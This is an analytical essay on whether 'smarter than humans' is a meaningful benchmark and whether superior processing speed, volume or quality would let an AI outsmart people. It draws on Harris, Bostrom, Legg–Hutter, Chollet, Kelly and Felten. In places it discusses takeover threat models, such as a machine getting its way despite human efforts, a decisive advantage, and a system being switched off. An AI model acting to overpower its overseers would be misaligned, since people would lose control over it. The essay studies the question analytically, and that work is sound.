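# "Smarter than humans" as a benchmark for AI, and whether faster, larger and better information processing is enough to outsmart people

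## The claim and the terms it uses

"Smarter than humans" is the benchmark on which many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence turn. The reasoning usually starts from a view of what intelligence is. Brains take in information, work on it and produce decisions, and computers do the same with different parts. The parts of a computer are far faster than neurons, a company can buy as many of them as it can pay for, and programs keep getting better. So a machine will sooner or later process information faster than people do, in greater amounts and with better results, and people will then be unable to stop it from getting its way. In steps:

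1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
2. Machines can process information at a higher rate, in greater volume and with better quality than human brains can.
3. Superior rate, volume and quality are enough to outsmart people.
4. Therefore machines can outsmart people.

Probably the plainest public statement of this claim is *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk given in June 2016 by the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris. Harris (2016) said that anyone who doubts that people will build superintelligent AI (roughly, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) must reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that humans do not stand near the peak of possible intelligence. To support the first, he pointed out that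 machines already beat people at narrow tasks, and that brains, which are only atoms, think flexibly across many tasks.

Harris reaches step 2 by assuming that improvement will continue and that there is room above the human level. None of his assumptions amounts to step 3, the sufficiency claim. Instead, he asks how people could understand, let alone constrain, a mind that makes progress so quickly. Step 1 does not establish step 3 either. Intelligence may well consist of information processing, but it doesn't follow that every increase in processing increases intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, does long division faster than any mathematician but poses no threat to one.

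### Harris's arithmetic

Harris held that machines would exceed people "by virtue of speed alone". He deliberately left quality out of his example by imagining an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He said that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it. In a week, it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work.

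The multiplication is right, since a million weeks is about 19,200 years. If anything, the figure is low, because researchers don't work around the clock. At forty hours a week, they would need more than 80,000 years to match 20,000 years of unbroken thought. A millionfold speedup also turns a six-month lead over a competitor into 500,000 years, which is why Harris thought that even a rumour of such a machine could drive governments to extremes.

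The problem is the word "so", with which Harris infers the speed of a mind from the speed of its parts. Seven years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had applied the same factor to a single component. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay called *Superintelligence*, wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, applies the factor to a whole mind, but only as a supposition. In a passage quoted in Milan (2024), *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom wrote that if a whole brain emulation (a working copy of a particular brain in software) ran a million times faster than the original, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours times a million is about 913 years, so this calculation is also about right.

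### Why circuit speed is not thinking speed

To work out how fast a machine thinks from how fast its transistors switch, one has to know how many steps a thought takes. Suppose a transistor switches *c* times as fast as a neuron fires, and a machine needs *k* sequential transistor steps to do the work of one neural step. Then the machine thinks *c*/*k* times as fast as the brain. Harris takes *c* to be a million and implicitly assumes that *k* is one. But *k* depends on the program and the layout of the chip, and nothing in electronics fixes its value.

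It is also unclear what counts as a step. This problem came up in an older philosophical dispute over the argument that a brain which recognises something in under a second has time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row, and so cannot work like a conventional program. A University of Hong Kong teaching page answers that the count depends on how complex each step is. Clicking "print", for example, is one step for the user but a great many for the computer. Brains also work in a massively parallel way, while computers work largely in serial, according to Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* A moving tennis ball, for instance, activates many brain cells together. A machine without enough parallel hardware would have to do the same operations in sequence, and would lose part of its speed.

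In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. This makes the speed ratio *c* at least ten million. They then grant that one neural spike might take a thousand transistor operations in series, which still leaves the machine 10,000 times faster. They offer the calculation to show what physics permits, not as a forecast. It covers the signal that a spike carries but not the computation by which a neuron "decides" to fire, and they see no scientific consensus on how much computation that takes.

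With a speedup of 10,000 times, Harris's week yields about 190 years of work instead of 20,000, which is still a great deal, but with a speedup of 100 times it yields less than two. His conclusion can therefore hold despite a large error in the speedup, but not an unlimited one, and the true speedup has to be measured on systems that think.

Current language models allow a partial measurement of speed. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that this is slow because each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a text of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes through the whole model. *Exstill* (2026) describes chips designed around particular small models, one of which produces 19,921 tokens a second in each stream of text. A transistor that switches a billion times a second switches about fifty thousand times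 while that chip produces one token. The chip is 38 times faster than a GPU, the general-purpose processor on which most models run, so it produces a two-thousand-token chain of reasoning in a tenth of a second instead of nearly four seconds. Most of that difference comes from the chip's design rather than from transistor speed.

A person talking at an ordinary pace produces three or four tokens a second, so the machine's raw output is already thousands of times faster than speech. This comparison doesn't measure how much thought each token carries, and this is a small model.

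*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) counts processing speed as only partly cognitive, because it depends on hardware and the network as well as on the thinking strategies a system uses and the knowledge it can connect to the problem. Reasoning models give up speed on purpose by writing out long working before they answer. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) found that GPT-5, since overtaken, read, wrote and did simple sums quickly but often took a long time in its "thinking" mode. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in an interview with Aventine that "the faster the machine, the faster you get the wrong answer".

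Thinking faster also doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. In an example from Bostrom's book that Milan quotes, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would see a dropped teacup take hours to reach the carpet. Its own laboratory experiments would seem just as slow. If a tenth of a year's research consists of experiments that nobody can speed up or simulate, the year's work takes at least five weeks however fast the researcher thinks. Harris's figure of 20,000 years doesn't allow for this waiting, so it is plausible, if at all, only for work like mathematics that needs no experiments.

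### Rate, volume and quality

Neith reports in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, compares information in the nervous system to blood, which has a measurable volume and flow rate. Below, rate means how much processing a system does per unit of time, so a system with a higher rate does the same thinking sooner. Volume means how much processing it does in total, through more copies, attempts or memory. Quality means how good the result is for a given amount of processing, including whether the system can reach results that no amount of extra time or copies would produce.

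The terms "faster", "larger" and "better" follow the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* compares these forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

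Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. Its advantage is volume, so it suits work that divides into parts, such as reading all the filings and headlines that reach an investment firm, but it is poorly suited to other work. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

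Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. The usual example is the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee with a thousand years, or a thousand chimpanzees with one year, would not work out algebra.

The finance models in *Exstill* show all three differences on a small scale. The smaller model runs twelve streams at once at 19,921 tokens a second each, or about 239,000 in total. The larger model, on its own chip design, runs four streams at 13,998 each, or about 56,000 in total. The smaller model is about 1.4 times as fast per stream and processes about four times as much in total, but the larger one gives more accurate answers. Which of them is better at information processing depends on what the processing is for.

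In practice, each of the three can also be converted into the others, though inefficiently and with uncertain results. A reasoning model turns rate into quality when it thinks for longer before answering. Bostrom argued that any form of superintelligence could in time build the other two. Volume seems to convert least well. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate output per scientist, and reported a fall of three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The estimate is informal, and others in the discussion attributed much of the decline to earlier scientists having already made the easy discoveries. On either account, discoveries did not increase in proportion to the number of researchers.

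### What digital systems have that brains lack

Bostrom's book listed advantages available to digital minds. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (June 2026), gives a current version of that list, with six properties that grow with computing power in a way that biological brains cannot match. The last column classifies each property by the terms above.

| Advantage | What it allows | Mainly a gain in |
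|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Rate |
| Internal processing speed | Running a chain of steps faster, or more steps side by side | Rate and volume |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in view at once; memorising large parts of the internet | Volume |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | Rate |
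| Lossless replication | Copying a system with its memories; pausing, restoring and multiplying it | Volume |
| Sharing of experience | Pooling what many copies learn, at high bandwidth | Volume |

Quality does not appear in the last column. Memory is a partial exception, since a system that holds an entire codebase in view may notice a connection that piecemeal reading would miss. Otherwise the list supports step 2 only for rate and volume, and the case for quality needs other evidence. Genewein and colleagues write that running more instances of a system does not make the individual model more intelligent, though a large organisation of such instances might be far more capable as a group. Brute-force search with more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and progress has come from searching more cleverly. Bostrom had likewise suspected in 2009 that better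 architectures and learning algorithms, although harder to predict, might matter more than processing power and memory.

High bandwidth may even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep models of the world, and of one another, because they can take in and share so little information. A machine without that bottleneck might never need such abstractions and so never acquire them. AI models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but it is unclear whether they do so sufficiently.

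### Outsmarting people, and three separate questions

Outsmarting people means getting one's way despite their efforts to prevent it, through better prediction, planning or persuasion rather than greater resources. A buyer who wins an auction simply by having more money has not outsmarted the other bidders. This definition is close to the one Yudkowsky and Soares give for intelligence in If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, which is the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. Predictions can be scored objectively by how much probability they gave to what happened, but steering can be scored only once the chosen outcome is known. Outsmarting is steering against opposition, so it depends on the opponents as well as the machine.

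The same two writers hold a strong version of the sufficiency claim. They write in If Anyone Builds It that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and they offer the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent. The precedent is awkward because the Spaniards also had steel, horses and local allies, and smallpox helped them, so it is hard to say how much of the conquest was due to outsmarting.

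The argument raises three questions that discussions often conflate. The first is whether "smarter than humans" is a coherent comparison, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly denies. The second is whether superior information processing is enough to outsmart people. The third is whether the superiority must be general or a lead in one skill would be enough, especially the skill of building AI, which drives the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described in 1965.

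The answers can differ, as the chess program Stockfish shows. It defeats any human at chess, but nobody can say whether it is smarter than its opponent overall, since it can do nothing else. Its superiority is enough to win without being general and without any overall ranking. If the opponent can also switch it off, Stockfish is still better at chess as measured by win rates, but that superiority is no longer enough to secure the win. It would need abilities well beyond chess, and even those might not be enough if the opponent switched it off before the first move.

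## Mathematical measures of intelligence and the rankings they give

An overall ranking needs some way to combine results on different tasks, so Stockfish's strength at chess doesn't give it a place in one. Suppose an AI and a person each take three tests, marked out of ten, and an improved version of the AI takes the same tests later.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, task 3 counting half |
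|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Person | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Improved AI | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 8.75 |

The first AI leads the person by four points on each of the first two tasks and trails by six on the third. With equal weights, the AI is ahead overall. With weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the person is ahead, as happens whenever the third task carries more than 40% of the weight.

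The improved AI leads on every task by at least half a point, so it wins under every possible weighting. This is an example of dominance, in which one system is at least as good as another on every task considered and better on at least one.

Most interesting comparisons between people and machines resemble the first case more than the second. A single scale of intelligence therefore needs weights that don't depend on personal taste.

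### The Legg–Hutter measure

The best-known attempt to find such weights is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After surveying definitions by psychologists and computer scientists, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing.

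In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

The measure adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, described as a rule that gives its next action (or the probability of each action) after any history of events.
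- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.
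- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

A finite total cannot be divided equally among infinitely many environments, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that doesn't yet know its environment should likewise treat simple ones as more likely, and the weights express those probabilities.

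*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The objection has some force, because even if preferring simple explanations is a good rule for prediction, it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple worlds deserves more credit.

The resulting order is sensible for simple agents. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked, and usually repeats the best one, ranks above Deep Blue. Learners that remember further back or look further ahead rank higher still.

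Legg and Hutter's measure defines a comparison between people and machines, but they could not say where a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wondered whether a person would score much better than some learning algorithms.

AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives the simpler ones more probability, works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute K in general.

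Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, stress that AIXI is best on the weighted average across environments, not in every environment. A more specialised algorithm, such as a large language model's training procedure, may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. They no longer use the score literally. They use it to support their picture of intelligence as a continuum that extends well past people, but they define their thresholds for AGI and superintelligence by human performance.

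### Results count, processing does not

The formula has no term for how fast or how much an agent processes information. The agent and environment take turns, with no limit on how long the agent takes to move. A system that thinks for a century before every move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a microsecond each. More memory or more copies raise the score only if they lead to better actions.

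Legg and Hutter deliberately score only performance. They would give full marks to an enormous look-up table of precomputed answers if it performed well enough. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. The only kind of speed that raises an agent's score is learning from few observations, since an agent that spots a biased coin sooner wins more tosses.

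The measure therefore supports the step from "processes more" to "is smarter" only if the extra processing produces better results. The improvement can be very small. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for merely linear gains in intelligence. But real opponents can act while a system is still computing, so the measure probably understates the value of speed in a conflict.

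Even a maximal score doesn't guarantee success on a given occasion. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. For Legg and Hutter, intelligence means choosing what is most likely to work given what one knows, so an opponent who knows something the agent doesn't can still win.

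### How far the reference machine can move a score

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so to define K, Legg and Hutter have to pick a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other.

For many purposes this constant is negligible when the data are long, but in the intelligence score it appears in an exponent. If the imitating program is 100 bits long, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Those 100 bits make the most difference for short programs, which carry most of the weight.

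Legg and Hutter knew that choosing a different machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents so long as the machine was simple, and they described their measure as objective. Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter called the score "entirely subjective" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

One of their proofs uses a single environment designed to make AIXI fail. It starts with the first action taken by AIXI when built on some ordinary reference machine. In the designed environment, that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. The proof then measures intelligence using a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On this measure, the same AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at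 least 0.999.

Another proof keeps the scoring the same but changes the assumptions built into AIXI. Leike and Hutter give it a "dogmatic prior", under which it starts out almost certain that any departure from a prescribed policy will bring zero reward for ever. While it follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this belief, so it never departs from the policy unless it expects almost no reward from following it. If the task is to predict a string of bits and the prescribed policy gets every third bit right, AIXI with this prior also gets a third of them right, whereas tossing a coin would get about half. With a suitable reference machine, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

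AIXI has unlimited processing by definition, but it can still do worse than choosing actions by coin flip if it starts with a bad assumption and explores too little. More processing would not help. This constructed case doesn't show how often real systems get stuck in this way, but it rules out the idea that enough processing must be sufficient whatever a system starts from.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such perverse machines are unnatural choices, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt let machines simulate each other and looked for a stable distribution over them, but none exists. Another option is to require that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then the standard machine has to be chosen.

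Careful test design can reduce the problem. The C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, consists of puzzles such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j. Its designers made sure that each puzzle has one answer much simpler than the rest, so changing the machine matters less. But the test measures only the ability to spot patterns, not the ability to act in a world that reacts.

Any reasonable reference machine would probably rank a competent learner above a random one. There is much less reason to expect all of them to give the same ranking for a person and an AI with very different strengths. Genewein and colleagues now accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, though theorists often dismiss it as irrelevant in the limit.

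### The no-free-lunch theorems

One way to try to avoid choosing weights is to count every problem equally, which is possible for a finite set of problems. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that under equal counting, whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on the others.

Suppose ten objects each have a hidden label, yes or no, and a learner has seen nine of the labels. Of the 1,024 ways to label the objects, two match the nine known labels, one with a yes for the tenth object and one with a no. If all the labellings are equally likely, any guess about the tenth label has a 50% chance of being right, no matter how well the learner reasons.

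Critics have used these theorems to argue that general intelligence is impossible, and therefore that no machine could be smarter than people in every area. But this argument proves too much, since it also implies that a person is no better at learning than a tossed coin. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't weight all environments equally.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that weighting all possible datasets equally amounts to assuming that data are almost always noise, because nearly all possible datasets are. By the bound they use, fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Real data, however, can be compressed a great deal.

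Researchers have shown that quite different kinds of real data share some structure. They rearranged tables about airline delays and web page clicks into the form of images, then trained computer-vision networks on them. The networks still generalised, although the images had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a 2020 language model long since overtaken by newer ones, strongly favoured simple number sequences over complex ones. Its larger versions did so more strongly, and even untrained networks of the same design shared the bias.

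The no free lunch theorems rule out a system that is better than another at every conceivable problem, because any advantage on some problems is offset by worse performance on others. But they allow a system to be better at everything people care about and worse on patternless data that nobody will ever encounter. Wolpert and Macready conclude in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that beating random performance requires knowledge of the particular problem. A superhuman AI's advantage would therefore have to come from assumptions that fit the actual world, whether a designer builds them in or the system learns them.

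### Chollet's alternative: efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet drew a different conclusion from the same theorems. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) rejects a single absolute scale and defines intelligence relative to a chosen scope of tasks. Within that scope, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skill, not how much skill it has. Its score for each task is roughly proportional to how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered, divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience.

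The division is there because developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, as ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's benchmark, puts it. If one learner scores 90 on a puzzle test after 1,000 practice puzzles and another scores 80 after ten, the first has the better result. Leaving prior knowledge aside, though, the second gained eight points per practice puzzle, compared with 0.09 for the first.

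If a measure rewards quick learning and adjusts for prior knowledge, an AI that has read much of the internet could beat a person at most tasks and still rank below that person in intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards quick learning, but it doesn't adjust for the knowledge an agent brings to the test.

To make the comparison fair, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require only knowledge close to what humans have innately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes ARC's standard as the ordinary person facing a new puzzle, a standard that is hard to meet by adding training data. The paper also identifies a risk that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

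Efficiency is also harder to measure than it seems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as confirmation of Chollet's approach. The gap does show that accuracy alone leaves out large differences between systems. But the figure compares cost with performance, and a system could spend little on computing while relying heavily on experience or prior knowledge, or the reverse.

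Chollet's measure is relevant to whether machines can outsmart people mainly when a situation is new. A chess player who needed fewer practice games than Stockfish can still lose to it. But in a conflict unlike anything in its training data, a system that learns slowly may fall behind an opponent who adapts within hours. The measure also still has the problem of weights, since Chollet averages over the tasks in the chosen scope using subjective values for how much each one matters.

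Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six more definitions, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency, and finds that none is widely accepted. He then proposes one that combines accurate prediction of the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen holds that such definitions are more or less satisfactory for a purpose, not simply right or wrong. There is also dispute over whether intelligence is a single thing that can be defined.

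### Ranking without agreed weights

If no particular set of weights is required, "smarter than" is a partial ordering, which means it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. "Smaller than" works the same way for boxes if it means "fits inside". A shoebox fits inside a crate, but a long thin box and a short wide one may not fit inside each other, and "smaller" is still a meaningful word even though it leaves that pair unranked.

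Dominance is a demanding standard, but it uses only the order of the scores on each task, so a point on one test doesn't have to be worth the same as a point on another. When neither side dominates, people can still agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. In the opening example, everyone who gives the third task between 10% and 30% of the weight must rank the first AI above the person, even though the AI doesn't dominate.

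Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. A machine with a 99% chance of beating people at any given task would beat them at all of 100 tasks only about 37% of the time, if the tasks were independent (which real tasks are not). Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over the full set of computable environments, so even AIXI does not dominate an agent that does nothing. This is because whenever two agents would act differently at some point, there is an environment that rewards one agent's choice forever and punishes the other's.

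A claim that a machine is smarter than humans therefore needs a limited list of tasks. If the machine dominates on that list, the claim is true however the tasks are weighted. Otherwise, it depends on the weights. In a conflict, the circumstances largely determine which tasks matter. If the outcome depends on the third task in the table, the person beats the first AI by eight points to two, despite the AI's higher average.

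## The objection that "smarter than humans" has no meaning

People who predict that machines will become smarter than humans seldom say at which tasks. In an April 2017 essay against the idea of superhuman AI, Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". If he is right, warnings about smarter-than-human machines have no content, so nobody can confirm or refute them.

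### Many dimensions

Kelly asks how to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He knows of no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but squirrels are poor at most of what people do well. Calculators and search engines also each outperform people in one respect. Kelly compares the usual ranking of intelligence to the old "ladder" of evolution, in which fish led up to reptiles and reptiles to mammals, although every species alive today has been evolving for the same length of time.

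Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be best at everything, so a mind that does many things, like a Swiss Army knife, will do each of them worse than a specialist would. Machines have long beaten people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects AIs to become "extra-human" in the same way, with abilities outside human experience but not above it.

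These two arguments don't fit together well. If "better than people at everything" had no meaning, the claim that someone will build such a machine couldn't be false, and Kelly wouldn't need an engineering argument against it. That argument is a prediction, and it supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. A Swiss Army knife's blade cuts worse than a chef's knife but far better than fingernails. Likewise, a general system could lose to every specialist program and still beat people at each task.

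The computer scientist Edward Felten answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but argues that "smarter than humans" would still have meaning if it did. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw, hit accurately, hit with power and judge which pitches to leave alone. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better centre fielder than he is, however one weights the skills. This kind of dominance is enough to refute Kelly's claim as he stated it.

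A reader objected under the post that the example begs the question, because everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. The reader is right that dominance needs a list, but people who disagree about a particular danger can often supply one. Someone who worries that an AI will break into a power company's network can name most of the skills involved without defining intelligence. Felten also concedes to Kelly that neither side will dominate for a long time, since he expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

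*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodied this kind of objection on 1 April, about three weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. The paper claims to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. It points out that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, weight or volume, or perhaps to the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. It then argues that because there are infinitely many such metrics, any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. Container ships are larger than humans, so something must be wrong with the argument, and replacing "largeness" with "intelligence" does not fix it.

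According to a footnote in the parody, lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". A container ship is taller, wider and heavier than a person, so it is larger whichever of these measures is used. A lamp post is taller than a person but thinner, so whether it is "larger" depends on what one wants to know. The parody shows that a machine could exceed human intelligence as clearly as a ship exceeds human size, but it gives no reason to think that any actual AI is more like the ship than the lamp post.

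Another of its mock proofs is that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone. Kelly makes a serious version of this point when he proposes that people combine their minds with new kinds of machine thinking to solve hard problems. The statement is true of size, but that doesn't help a person standing in front of the machine. A human and a machine together may not think better than the machine alone, because the human can overrule a correct answer.

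### Large gaps and near-ties

Whether an AI is more like the ship or the lamp post depends on how strongly its abilities correlate. Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the word "intelligence" on this basis. It describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is short for a long list of claims about things such as free weights, wrestling and grip, which will probably all turn out true or false together. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win a fight and the other lift more. Similarly, Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but nobody can say objectively whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

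Alexander adds that people could fairly give up the word "strength" if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights. His defence can therefore be tested, and the evidence among people supports it. Verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, nearly as closely as the grip strength of a person's two hands (0.76). He also notes that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on both halves of the test.

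But correlations between abilities among people, or among successive versions of one kind of program, don't show that the same abilities go together when we compare a person with a machine. A child who can multiply eight-digit numbers in her head is probably good at other schoolwork too, while a calculator can do none of it.

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, but point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from the same book, reports that over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for whatever produces differences like this one. They expect a lack of definitions to protect people from machines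 no more than ignorance of chemistry protects them from a forest fire.

This reply succeeds where Felten's can't because it doesn't need dominance. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 post on the newsletter AGI Friday, concedes that adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way, but argues that at some point this stops mattering. Chimpanzees survive because people let them. The comparison does overstate what an individual human mind can do, though, because the seventy-seven prizes went to members of a species with libraries, laboratories and centuries of earlier chemistry. A chemist who grew up without any of these would not have won one either.

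In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider cases where each of two people is better at something. They grant that it may be hard to say which of two siblings is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, they think it silly to insist that the two are equally smart. Counting skills is imprecise, since writing sonnets and writing limericks could be two skills or one, but only a very odd way of dividing up skills would reverse a score of two thousand to one.

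Near-ties don't behave like equal scores. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. In Chang (2002), *The possibility of parity*, she calls such things "on a par" and gives the example of a career in accounting and one in skydiving. One of her arguments relies on small improvements, and it also applies to Alexander's pair, Einstein and Beethoven. If the two had been exactly equal in intelligence, an Einstein with one more good idea would have been smarter than Beethoven. Few people would accept that, so the two can't have been exactly equal.

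If an AI and a person are on a par in this sense, there is no exact moment when the AI catches up, and a modest improvement doesn't put it ahead. An announcement that a model has just passed "human level" then mostly reflects the choice of test. AGI Friday compares the difficulty to naming the day on which a baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. Nobody can name that day, but it has certainly passed by the time the child starts school. The replies to Kelly therefore defend claims about large gaps in intelligence, but his objection still largely holds for near-ties, and no one has said how large a gap has to be.

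### Growth curves need more than a ranking

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a narrower complaint in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book. He observes that Bostrom writes differential equations for intelligence, as if it were a quantity with a single value. Davis expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but he thinks the argument depends on it, especially where Bostrom concludes that AI will go from human to superhuman intelligence quickly. Processing speed, brain size and memory are quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence.

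The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes two ways in which things can lack a common measure. Either nobody can say by how much one exceeds the other, or nobody can even rank them. Suppose that four generations of AI score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some scale, so that each is twice as intelligent as the last. Relabelling the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 preserves every ranking but turns explosive growth into steady growth. If only the ranking is real, there is no fact about whether the growth was explosive or steady. Felten and Alexander defend rankings, so their replies don't support a claim that intelligence will grow exponentially.

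The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, responded in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The paper notes that Bostrom offered his equations only as an illustration and suggested a profile of many abilities as an alternative. MIRI prefers a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't mention intelligence. Chalmers argues that if people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build systems that program better still. If other reasoning abilities rise along with programming ability, they will grow rapidly too.

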